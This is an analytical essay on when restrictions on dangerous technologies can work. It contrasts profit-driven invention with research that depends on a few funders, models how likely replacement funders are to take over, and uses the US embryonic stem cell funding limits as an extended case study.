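# Deciding which dangerous technologies to restrict: market-driven invention and research that depends on a few funders

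## Two reasons a technology gets developed

Governments, research funders and scientific bodies sometimes try to stop or slow a technology because they expect it to do serious harm. They ban it by treaty or statute, refuse to fund research on it, classify the results, or control the materials it needs. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen attempts to restrict a technology and found a mixed record. States have largely respected a protocol against blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998. The American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed because code is easy to copy and send. Such differences depend partly on who wants a technology and who will pay for it.

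Someone weighing a restriction usually cares about the *capability*, meaning what a technology lets someone do, rather than any one device or project. For example, blinding soldiers at a distance is a capability, and a particular laser is only one of several devices that might provide it.

*Incentive-driven invention* continues because a private actor expects to capture more value from it than it costs. The AI models that companies build to sell are the obvious current example. In his literature survey *The Economics of Invention*, Richard Nelson (1959) stressed how strongly perceived profit opportunities motivate inventors. *Funding-dependent research* offers no expected private return and continues only while particular funders choose to pay for it. Work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, comes close to this. Governments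 complicate the division because several of them may fund a weapon that has no civilian buyer. *State demand*, a government's willingness to pay for military or strategic reasons whatever the market offers, therefore needs separate attention.

### The argument

The case for treating the two classes differently uses two more terms. *Capturable value* is the part of a technology's total benefit that its developer can collect as income. *Replacement funding* is money from other sources that replaces what a funder provided before withdrawing.

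1. A capability comes into existence only if somebody pays for its development until it works.
2. A restriction therefore prevents the capability only if it stops everyone who would pay, including those who would start paying after the first payer stopped.
3. If the capability promises private actors more capturable value than it costs them, stopping one developer leaves the reward in place for the next, and the market supplies replacement funding.
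4. If it promises no such return, and no state wants it for strategic reasons, only a small set of funders has any reason to pay. When they stop, nobody may take their place.
5. So prevention is most feasible for funding-dependent research.

This pairing draws on several literatures and has no single originator. Economists of research explained why some work has no private backer, and writers on arms control and technological restraint studied why some bans hold. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) comes fairly close to the pairing. It lists features that seem to have helped past restraint, including long development paths with no profitable uses along the way and strong ownership of a technology by a single institution.

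The argument depends heavily on the number of possible funders, because each additional one makes it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project. Suppose that each of *n* funders decides independently and has a probability *p* of wrongly judging such a project worth paying for. The chance that at least one of them pays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 14% with three funders and about 92% with fifty. Sandberg discusses this effect as the *unilateralist's curse*. When one actor is enough to bring about the result, a large group of well-meaning actors will probably include one who makes the mistake. Real funders share advisers and watch each other's decisions, so the calculation overstates the danger somewhat, but having more funders still increases it. The prospect of profit raises both *p* and *n*.

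### Why some research has no private payer

Economists gave the standard explanation for why people fund research that promises them no income around 1960. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Any purchaser can also reproduce it cheaply and undercut the seller. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow's example is a metal found to resist high heat. A complete patent system would charge everyone who relied on that property, including later inventors who examined related metals because of it. No workable law covers all of these uses.

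Arrow had two further reasons for expecting markets to underinvest in research. Research is risky, and insuring researchers against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Information also costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price that rewards the inventor keeps some users away.

Even with a perfect patent, an inventor doesn't collect all of an invention's value. Suppose an invention lowers the unit cost of a good from *c* to *c′* in a competitive industry. The inventor can charge a royalty of at most *c* − *c′*, because firms would return to the old method if it were higher. If the saving is modest, he charges all of it, the price stays at *c*, and he captures the whole benefit the invention actually delivers. If the saving is drastic, he earns most with a royalty that lets the price fall below *c*, so buyers gain from the lower price. From this, Arrow tentatively inferred a bias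 against major inventions.

The shortfall is greatest in basic research, which is mostly used in other people's inventions. Nelson had made a similar case in another 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". *Funding Conditions, the Public-Private Portfolio and the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans and Murray, 2010) quotes a passage in which he argued that basic research goes best when researchers choose their own direction and share all their results, but that a sponsor in a competitive economy who shares everything cannot keep all the gains. Arrow concluded that reaching the best level of research would require funding from government or another agency not governed by profit and loss.

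Private underinvestment explains why funding-dependent research exists, but it doesn't show whether a given project depends on funding. Underinvestment means that there is too little research, not that there is none, which is what prevention requires. According to the National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research*, economists claim that without public money or patents, firms would do less basic research than society should want, not that such research would cease. Kiesling (2006) argues that an actor will provide a good if its own marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost, however many others enjoy it free.

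A private actor develops a technology when *sB* > *C*, where *B* is the total benefit, *s* is the share the developer can collect and *C* is the developer's cost. If *B* is a billion dollars and *C* is ten million, any share above 1% is enough, even if other people get nearly all the value. The share also varies between firms, since a company with many product lines can use more unexpected findings than one with few. Work is funding-dependent only where *sB* stays below *C* for every private actor who might take it up, which is a much stronger condition than Nelson or Arrow set out to establish.

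Developers also leave harm to outsiders out of their calculations unless liability or regulation makes them count it. A capability can therefore be profitable to build even if it does more harm than good. Markets can also overfund research, as the National Academies volume explains. In a patent race, finishing a week earlier may be worth a great deal to the winner while adding very little benefit for everyone else.

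Nelson later decided that his early account was too simple. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he conceded that he had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the natural laws and phenomena that basic research uncovers. He also observed that most modern research, including university research, is in fields with practical purposes, such as oncology and computer science. Both corrections affect how a technology is classified. If courts begin to allow patents on a kind of finding, *s* rises, and research that only a public agency would have supported may attract investors even though the science is the same.

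A public grant is weak evidence that a project depends on public money. In Gans and Murray's model, many projects with high scientific merit and immediate applications find private money when public funds are absent. Terence Kealey, whose 1996 book is the subject of Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, went further and held that scientific research would do better without government support. Even if he were right about science as a whole, some lines of research might still fail to find a new backer, especially those that their own practitioners had come to think dangerous.

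### What it means for a restriction to work

People who call a restriction successful can mean different things by it. *Prevention* keeps a capability from existing anywhere over a stated period. *Delay* makes it arrive later than it otherwise would. *Relocation* moves the work to another country or another funder. A *change of form* gives people much the same capability by a route the rule does not cover.

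Clear cases of prevention are hard to find. A 1977 convention prohibited hostile environmental modification, and militarily useful weather control still does not exist. But Sandberg notes that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, so the treaty may have banned something nobody could do well anyway. Delay is easier to document, and it can be accidental. Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog gives the example of England, which did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

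Restricting one source of funding can shift research to others, as happened with embryonic stem cells. In 1996 the United States Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders carried on, and some states began to pay for the research so that it would not move abroad. Restrictions can also change the form a technology takes. Chemists responded to legal restrictions on recreational drugs by developing designer drugs that the laws did not cover. Something similar may have happened with the protocol on blinding lasers, since militaries have gone on to develop weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment.

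Which of these results counts as success depends on the purpose. If the aim is to prevent the capability from existing at all, relocation is a failure, and possibly a bad one if the work moves to less careful researchers. A funder that only wants to keep its own money out of the work may be content with relocation.

### Whether prevention can last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, which Sandberg quotes, is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had completed most of it by 1991, although the machining of Babbage's day was probably good enough to build it.

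If the conjecture is true, every case of prevention is only a delay. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because prevention is defined over a set period and the conjecture has no timeline. A funder planning for the next fifty years can accept the conjecture and still ask whether anyone will pay for the technology in that time. Babbage's machine, for example, was not built for about 170 years. The familiar claim that technology is inevitable goes further, since it usually implies that restrictions don't even affect the timing.

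The evidence for the conjecture is also biased towards things that somebody eventually built, because abandoned ideas leave fewer records. Maas makes this point about the historical record in Verfassungsblog, where he lists abandoned projects such as nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The nuclear programmes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each state that gave up the bomb did so when nuclear weapons already existed or soon would. Its decision limited their spread but did not prevent their development.

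### Using the time that a delay buys

Delaying a technology is worthwhile if something useful happens in the meantime. *Differential technology development* is the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies and slowing risk-increasing ones. Bostrom introduced the idea, and Sandbrink and co-authors stated it as a principle in 2022. In Sandberg's restatement, decision-makers should "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". In his clearest example, cryptographers are designing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, hoping to have it in place before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break current codes.

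Under this policy, a restriction on incentive-driven invention can succeed without preventing the technology altogether. A rule that only delays a profitable technology by five years may be enough if the safeguard arrives in four. Funders can also support protective projects instead of only withdrawing from harmful ones. A single willing funder is enough to start a project, so protective projects are hard to block for the same reason that harmful ones are hard to stop. Protective work may well need such a funder, since much of a safeguard's benefit goes to people who never pay for it.

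It is hard to know early enough which technologies raise the risk. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors misjudged the potential harm and benefits of his results and saw no reason to keep them secret. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. His work was a *precursor*, an earlier result that a dangerous capability needs and that may also have harmless uses. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technological paths whose harms are uncertain, and finds that the best form of regulation depends critically on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

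### When bans hold

Whether a restriction survives depends only partly on money. Sandberg used his cases to identify three conditions that favour a ban and three that work against it.

| | Bans can work when | Bans tend to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | it is large, expensive and visible, or the use is obvious | the work fits in small, cheap settings that are hard to monitor |
| Demand | nobody, or only a few, want the technology | people have strong incentives to get it |
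| Control | there is a single point of decision and enforcement | many regulators, developers or customers are involved |

Human reproductive cloning illustrates low demand. Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the ban succeeded simply because so few people wanted the technology. Nuclear weapons are harder for the argument to explain, because states have wanted them strongly and controls have still slowed their spread. The general secrets got out, but a bomb also requires scarce materials and difficult engineering, and governments could restrict access to both while pressing each other not to build one.

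The infrastructure needed for a capability can matter as much as the motive for building it. States may badly want a technology and still struggle to get it if it requires an enrichment plant. Funding-dependent research has few funders partly because it is expensive. Once the cost falls far enough for one determined person to cover it, the absence of a market offers little protection, which is a real weakness in the case for prevention.

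Sandberg's conditions are patterns in examples he chose, and he does not test them against a full count of bans. He concludes that "none of the bans have been watertight", but finds that research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that try to obey the law and want funding and prestige, whereas drug traffickers are already breaking the law. This is a reason to act while a capability is still a research programme. However, people outside the field who have a stake in a technology seldom know about it at that stage, when they could influence it most, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

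## How to find out who pays for a technology and who would replace them

The first step in classifying a technology is to check whether anyone could expect to profit from it. If someone could, the work is incentive-driven. If nobody could, the next step is to count the funders who might pay anyway and estimate how willing each one is. Governments that work in secret and people with motives other than money are easy to overlook at both steps, so they need a separate search.

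### The market test

A private actor has reason to develop a technology when

*p* × *a* × *V* > *C*

This is the earlier condition *sB* > *C* with the chance of success, *p*, added. The total value is now written *V* instead of *B*, and the share the developer can collect is *a* instead of *s*. The cost, *C*, includes penalties, such as damage to a company's reputation and fines. Each fine is counted as its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

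The projects in this table are invented.

| Project | *p* | *a* | *V* | Expected income | *C* | Would a firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global safeguard | 50% | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $50 million | $1 billion | No |
| Niche product | 40% | 25% | $200 million | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Niche product with a 30% chance of a $50 million fine | 40% | 25% | $200 million | $20 million | $25 million | No |

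The safeguard is worth 5,000 times as much as the niche product, but no firm would build it, because the developer could collect only 0.01% of the benefit and would need 0.2% to break even. Solar geoengineering may be a real example, with enormous value that nobody can capture.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar problem with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from selling them earlier. Ethical objections also stood in the way, so a low *a* is at most part of the explanation. AI Impacts treats the uncertainty about who could capture the value as the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting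 a strong temptation, since a technology may have gone undeveloped because nobody stood to gain much from it.

The fine in the third row stops the niche product only if every possible developer has the same estimates and costs. A second firm that puts the chance of success at 60% expects $30 million and goes ahead. A third, in a country with no such fine, still has a cost of $10 million. Whether anyone invests depends on the developer with the most favourable numbers, so an analyst who uses the industry's average estimate will understate the chance of investment.

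Each precursor to a dangerous capability needs its own market test, because the precursors can pass even when the capability itself does not. Companies then pay for most of the development because they can sell the precursors, and the final step becomes cheap enough for a small grant to cover.

Nobody will know these quantities exactly, but rough ranges are often enough. In the safeguard example, *a* could be ten times higher without changing the answer. A modest error in any of the four numbers could change the answer for the fined niche product.

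### Does invention follow the money?

The market test is useful only if developers respond to expected income. Some of the best evidence comes from drugs, although a good drug creates its own market, so a link between sales and invention could mean that either one causes the other. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, regardless of what scientists discovered.

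Acemoglu and Linn estimated the "potential market" for each category of drug from how much of it people of each age used, holding that pattern fixed while population and incomes changed. They compared these estimates with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs. Much of that increase came from generics, which are copies of drugs no longer under patent. The increase was about 4% for non-generic drugs and 4–6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market.

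These effects look surprisingly large, partly because potential markets vary less than actual ones. A 1% change in the potential market went with a change of about 4% in the actual market, so invention grew roughly in proportion to sales. The results were similar when the economists used the markets of other rich countries and controlled for scientific advances. Research also seemed to respond to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happened, which suggests that a distant reward can attract investment.

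The model behind the study has a cut-off much like the market test. If each dollar of research on a drug produces improvements at a rate *δ*, the best drug earns a profit of *π* a year, and the interest rate is *r*, then improvements arrive at a rate of *δπ* − *r*. If that number is negative, no firm does any research on the drug, so no improvements arrive.

Policy can also change the reward. Acemoglu and Linn summarise a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three policy changes that made certain vaccines more profitable, including Medicare's decision in 1993 to pay for flu vaccination. She found a significant increase in clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases concerned. Because all three changes raised profits, they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a restriction lowers profits.

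Inventors also responded to energy prices, though less strongly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher prices led to more energy-saving inventions. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports that solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975, after the first energy crisis. Across 11 technologies, he estimates that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years.

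Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response in 18 OECD countries: energy prices that were 10% higher over five years were associated with 3.4% more green inventions. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) estimate that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon (the damage its emissions do) would increase clean patenting by about a third. They also found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies. If inventors in other fields are equally specialised, a new reward may take time to attract people who can do the work.

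Factors other than price also affected patenting. Popp (1998), in the working-paper version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, noted that patenting in a few technologies, including fuel cells, did not jump during the energy crises. In most of the others, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this early peak to diminishing returns, because inventors had used up the easier ideas. In terms of the market test, *V* was still rising but *p* had fallen.

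The drug and energy studies both measure how much invention changes in fields that already have paying customers. Neither shows research stopping entirely when the expected income disappears, which is what preventing a technology requires. The studies are good evidence that a reward will attract funding, but weaker evidence that nobody will fund research without one.

### The replacement test

When the market for a technology is too small to attract companies, an analyst still has to find out who else might pay for it. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that malaria attracts too little drug research because the people who suffer from it have a limited ability to pay. Malaria research continues anyway because governments and foundations support it.

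Suppose the main funder withdraws and *n* others could afford to take over. If each would independently pay with probability *q*, the work continues with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is the formula given earlier for funders who make mistakes, but here *q* is the probability that a funder would pay for any reason.

If five possible funders each have a 10% chance of funding the work, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the work has a 41% chance of surviving. With fifty such funders, it has a 99.5% chance. A 90% chance that each funder will refuse therefore shouldn't reassure anyone when there are fifty of them. For a 95% chance that the work stops, *q* would have to be about 1% with five funders and about 0.1% with fifty.

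These figures apply to projects that one funder can pay for alone. If a project is expensive enough to need two, and each possible funder has a 10% chance of paying, it continues only 8% of the time with five possible funders but 97% of the time with fifty. High costs therefore make a restriction much more effective when there are few possible funders, and hardly more effective when there are many.

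The chance that stopped work restarts grows with time, just as it grows with the number of possible funders. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody starts paying. The chance of a restart is then 18% over ten years and 64% (1 − 0.98^50) over fifty, passing one half in the thirty-fifth year. A restriction like this looks like prevention in any one year, but over decades it offers a delay of uncertain length. Keeping the fifty-year risk below 5% would require an annual chance of about 0.1%.

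The annual chance will also change over time. It rises as equipment gets cheaper and other fields supply the precursors, and it may fall if the researchers who know the subject retire and nobody trains successors. A single figure for fifty years is therefore a crude summary, and it makes sense to repeat the estimate whenever costs change.

To estimate *n*, an analyst can list the agencies, foundations and donors that have paid for related work, then add others whose budgets and rules would allow them to pay. The best guide to *q* is what other funders did when one of them withdrew from similar research. Current funders are a biased sample. They may be much keener on the work than a random selection of organisations that could pay for it, because those that thought it was a bad idea may have left the field long ago.

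### Well-meaning funders who disagree

A replacement funder may be well-meaning rather than reckless, since the unilateralist's curse applies to both. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model the curse with unbiased people who each estimate a project's value with some random error and go ahead if their estimate is positive. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the project goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and pay too much.

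In one example, a harmful project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

Funders who know they are in this position can correct for it by demanding more from a project before they support it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad projects are equally common, two funders should each require an estimate about half a standard deviation above zero, and four should each require a full standard deviation. For the harmful project above, this rule would cut the four funders' chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%. If five funders instead agreed to follow a majority vote, their chance of backing the project would fall from 58% to about 3%.

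Agreement is hard to arrange when everyone must consent, because one party can block a good initiative just as one party can launch a bad one that the others refuse. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty and each has a 10% chance of declining, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues include cases like this under the unilateralist's curse.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the mathematics behind the unilateralist's curse but argues that institutions already deal with much of the problem. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a possible malaria drug does little damage by passing it on, because later stages of testing check for side effects. International negotiation also makes governments share information before they act. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with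 weak regulation and for new technologies. Most of the technologies that anyone proposes to prevent fall into these categories, so his argument is less reassuring here than for ordinary drug research.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more basic objection, that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg probably could not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to the others who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The disagreement affects whether a funder should go ahead when others refuse, but not the replacement test, since the work continues whether the willing funder is right or wrong.

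### When funders don't decide independently

If all the funders follow one adviser who has a 10% chance of approving the work, it has a 10% chance of surviving, whether there are five funders or fifty. Partial agreement is much less effective at stopping the work. If there is a 50% chance that all fifty funders follow the adviser, and otherwise they decide independently with a 10% chance of approval each, the work still survives 55% of the time.

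Uncertainty about *q* has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely. The average is 10%, but the work's chance of surviving with fifty funders is about 70%, well below the 99.5% that a definite 10% would give. If *q* is 1%, the work has a 60% chance of stopping. Running the calculation at both ends of the range is better than averaging *q* first, because the average hides the possibility that nobody is interested.

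Scientists sometimes create this dependence deliberately. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A joint decision like this removes the risk that one laboratory goes ahead on its own judgement, and it also allows every laboratory to restart at once.

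Dependence can also work against a restriction. One funder's withdrawal may make others more willing to pay, as happened with embryonic stem cell research. If withdrawal raises *q* from 10% to 20%, the chance of survival with five funders rises from 41% to 67%. An analyst who takes *q* from the period before the withdrawal would underestimate that chance.

### Payers who want something other than income

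State demand is the most serious gap in the market test. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that at about the same time the Soviet government decided to build a large new programme around genetic engineering. No company was going to buy the results. Someone who counted only the known funders could have concluded from the American decision that this kind of work was ending.

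The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and a year later established Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian agency at the centre of its new weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the programme's peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. The West did not learn the programme's full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

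When states want a technology, one state's refusal to develop it also depends on whether others refuse. A government that believes a rival is developing a weapon has more reason to develop its own, and secrecy makes that belief hard to check. When a capability has an obvious military use, an analyst should therefore estimate *q* separately for each capable state, and ask how it would change if that state began to suspect the others of developing the capability.

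The Soviet decision had scientific as well as military motives. Zilinskas notes that Soviet biology lagged behind at the time, and that scientists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country's research institutes. They wanted to do modern science, and weapons were a way to get the government to pay for it. It is hard to know how much this influenced the country's leaders, because the official documents remain secret and Biopreparat's own managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leaders made the decision.

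Prestige gives scientists a reason to pursue work that nobody will sell. They win honours and prizes for being first, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened science's old bias against acting alone. Prestige also encourages researchers to defend their field when outsiders question it, as Armstrong says virologists did over experiments with flu viruses. Scientists seeking prestige still need money for equipment, but they can redirect flexible grants or persuade a funder that had no interest in the work.

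Personal conviction matters most when the work is cheap. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an immense explosion and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit him with starting the British atomic bomb project by doing so. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. His willingness to help changed with the circumstances, which is a reason not to treat a past refusal as permanent.

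In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. More recently, Elizabeth Parrish underwent gene therapy, intended as an enhancement, without state oversight. Sandberg cites her as an example of an individual acting alone. When a project costs this little, anyone with the necessary skill and a strong enough belief could carry it out, and all of them count towards *n*. A list of agencies and foundations is then little help in predicting whether the work will stop.

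### Where to look for the money

Each kind of public record covers some payers and leaves out others.

| Record | Useful for finding | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | public funders, some foundations, and the researchers they support | rejected proposals, secret work, universities' own money and many private donors |
| Patents | inventors and companies that may expect income | trade secrets, secret patents and research with no product |
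| Venture deals | new companies and the investors behind them | research inside large companies and deals that nobody announces |
| Procurement records | goods and research that governments buy, including for the military | secret contracts and work in a state's own laboratories |

In the United States, for example, NIH RePORTER lists grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, and USAspending lists federal contracts. Databases like these are useful for identifying current funders but less helpful for estimating *q*, because the most useful information is which proposals a funder turned down and why. Programme officers and unsuccessful applicants may know this even without a public record. An analyst should also check whether a grant paid for the dangerous capability itself or for a harmless precursor, since a funder may support one and refuse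 the other.

Patents help mainly with the market test. They describe inventions in enough detail to distinguish closely related technologies, and Popp notes that counts of patents by application date track research activity well. A patent is valid only in the country that grants it, so an owner who files in several countries probably expects to sell in them. But most patents have little commercial value, so a single filing is weak evidence of a market.

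A lack of patents isn't strong evidence that companies have lost interest. Some would rather keep an invention secret than disclose it in a patent, and Popp points out that industries differ in how readily they patent. Under the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, officials can also order inventors to keep a patent secret if disclosure would harm national security. Sandberg thinks the system has been effective at keeping technologies out of the public domain.

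Venture deals show where investors expect a return, sometimes before there is a product to sell. They provide little information about large companies, which can pay for projects from existing income. Investors may also back a company for one product while its researchers develop something else. Job advertisements and scientific papers can show what a company's staff work on, so it helps to compare them with the deals.

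Procurement records can show state demand, but governments often hide the programmes that matter most. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet even American intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a passage in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. An analyst who finds nothing in public databases should therefore not take that as proof that no state is paying.

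## What happens to research when a funder withdraws

Between 2001 and 2009, the United States limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. American work in the field fell well behind for about three years, then mostly recovered as donors, states and foreign laboratories provided the support that the federal government would not. Economists' studies of ordinary funding losses, such as a narrowly missed grant or a cut to an agency's budget, help explain the recovery. In nearly all of these cases, though, many people besides the original funder wanted the work to continue.

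### What the stem cell policy forbade

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the more than 200 kinds of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to study development and find new treatments. With the methods of the time, collecting the cells meant destroying a human embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin reported the first isolation of the human cells in 1998. The biotechnology company Geron helped pay for the work because federal support was legally doubtful.

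The doubt came from the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, Congress's mid-1990s ban on federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. It was unclear whether the ban covered research on cells that somebody else had already taken from an embryo. The health department's chief lawyer concluded that it did not, because the cells are not embryos (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited proposals in August 2000, but the new Bush administration put them on hold before the agency had made any grants.

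On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal agencies could pay for research on cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, only if the lines already existed on that date. Agencies also could not pay anyone to make new lines. The policy did not limit private, state or local money. A scientist could accept that money alongside federal grants, but had to keep work on unapproved lines in a physically and organisationally separate laboratory. President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009.

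In 2001, scientists lost money they had expected for this research and the freedom to choose their materials, but nobody lost an existing federal grant. The policy also introduced the first regular federal funding for the field, about $24 million in 2005. But only 21 of the 78 approved lines were fit for research, and scientists actively used just four, according to a count cited by Moon and Cho (2014) in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*.

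### How far American research fell

Furman and colleagues wanted to estimate how much American research there would have been without the policy. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted the later American and foreign papers that cited them. Scientists generally cite the work they build on, so these citations are a rough measure of follow-on research.

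The American share might have fallen even without the policy, because science was spreading to other countries. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group the policy did not affect. Their main comparison field was RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998, and scientists considered it about as important as stem cells. Its techniques are so different that a stem cell laboratory could not easily switch to it.

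The estimated effect is a ratio of ratios:

effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American stem cell papers multiply by 1.2 and foreign ones by 2.4, while in RNA interference the figures are 1.8 and 2.0. The ratio of American to foreign growth is then 0.5 in stem cells and 0.9 in RNA interference. Dividing 0.5 by 0.9 gives about 0.56, so American stem cell output is about 44% lower than expected from the comparison field.

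The real shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. It was largest in 2003, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The number of papers began to fall in 2001, but the August policy can hardly have caused that year's fall, because projects took roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. They accept that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may also have discouraged researchers in the following years. If so, the prospect of losing money can alone slow a field.

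The result also depends somewhat on the comparison. The economists found a similar fall and recovery when they compared the stem cell papers with papers published next to them in the same journals. When they used research on adult or animal stem cells instead, American output fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrusted this second comparison because blocked scientists could move into that field. But such moves should have raised American output there and made the fall look larger. The smaller result suggests that American work on other stem cells also suffered, or that part of the fall had a cause common to all stem cell research.

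### Who recovered first

Research output at the 25 leading American universities dropped in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level. Other American institutions fell behind from 2001 and had only partly recovered by 2007. Averaged over the period, the shortfall was about 33% at the leading universities and 46% at the other institutions.

Furman and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the policy did least harm where private money was easy to find. Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, had about $50 million in donor support by 2006, and later received money from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Several Harvard scientists kept separate laboratories to comply with the federal rules. Raising the money and building these facilities still took a few years, which may account for much of the delay.

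State money arrived too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to fund research projects, in December 2005, when American output had already been rising for more than a year. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) put state support at $250 million in 2007, although Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the approved money had become research grants by then. The NIH spent $88 million on the field in the 2008 financial year. Nobody has a precise figure for private funding, but it seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement.

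In an opinion piece, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, Paul Sanberg even argued that the federal limits had increased stem cell funding worldwide by mobilising states, industry and philanthropists. He didn't measure this effect, and total funding might have grown just as fast without the limits. The state programmes are better evidence that withdrawal raised *q*, the chance that another funder would pay.

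### Where the work went

Vakili and colleagues were more sceptical about the damage. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared the authors' locations with those in other stem cell research and RNA interference. They sorted foreign countries into "flexible" countries, which generally allowed the research, and "constrained" countries, which typically banned it but permitted work on other stem cells.

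| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

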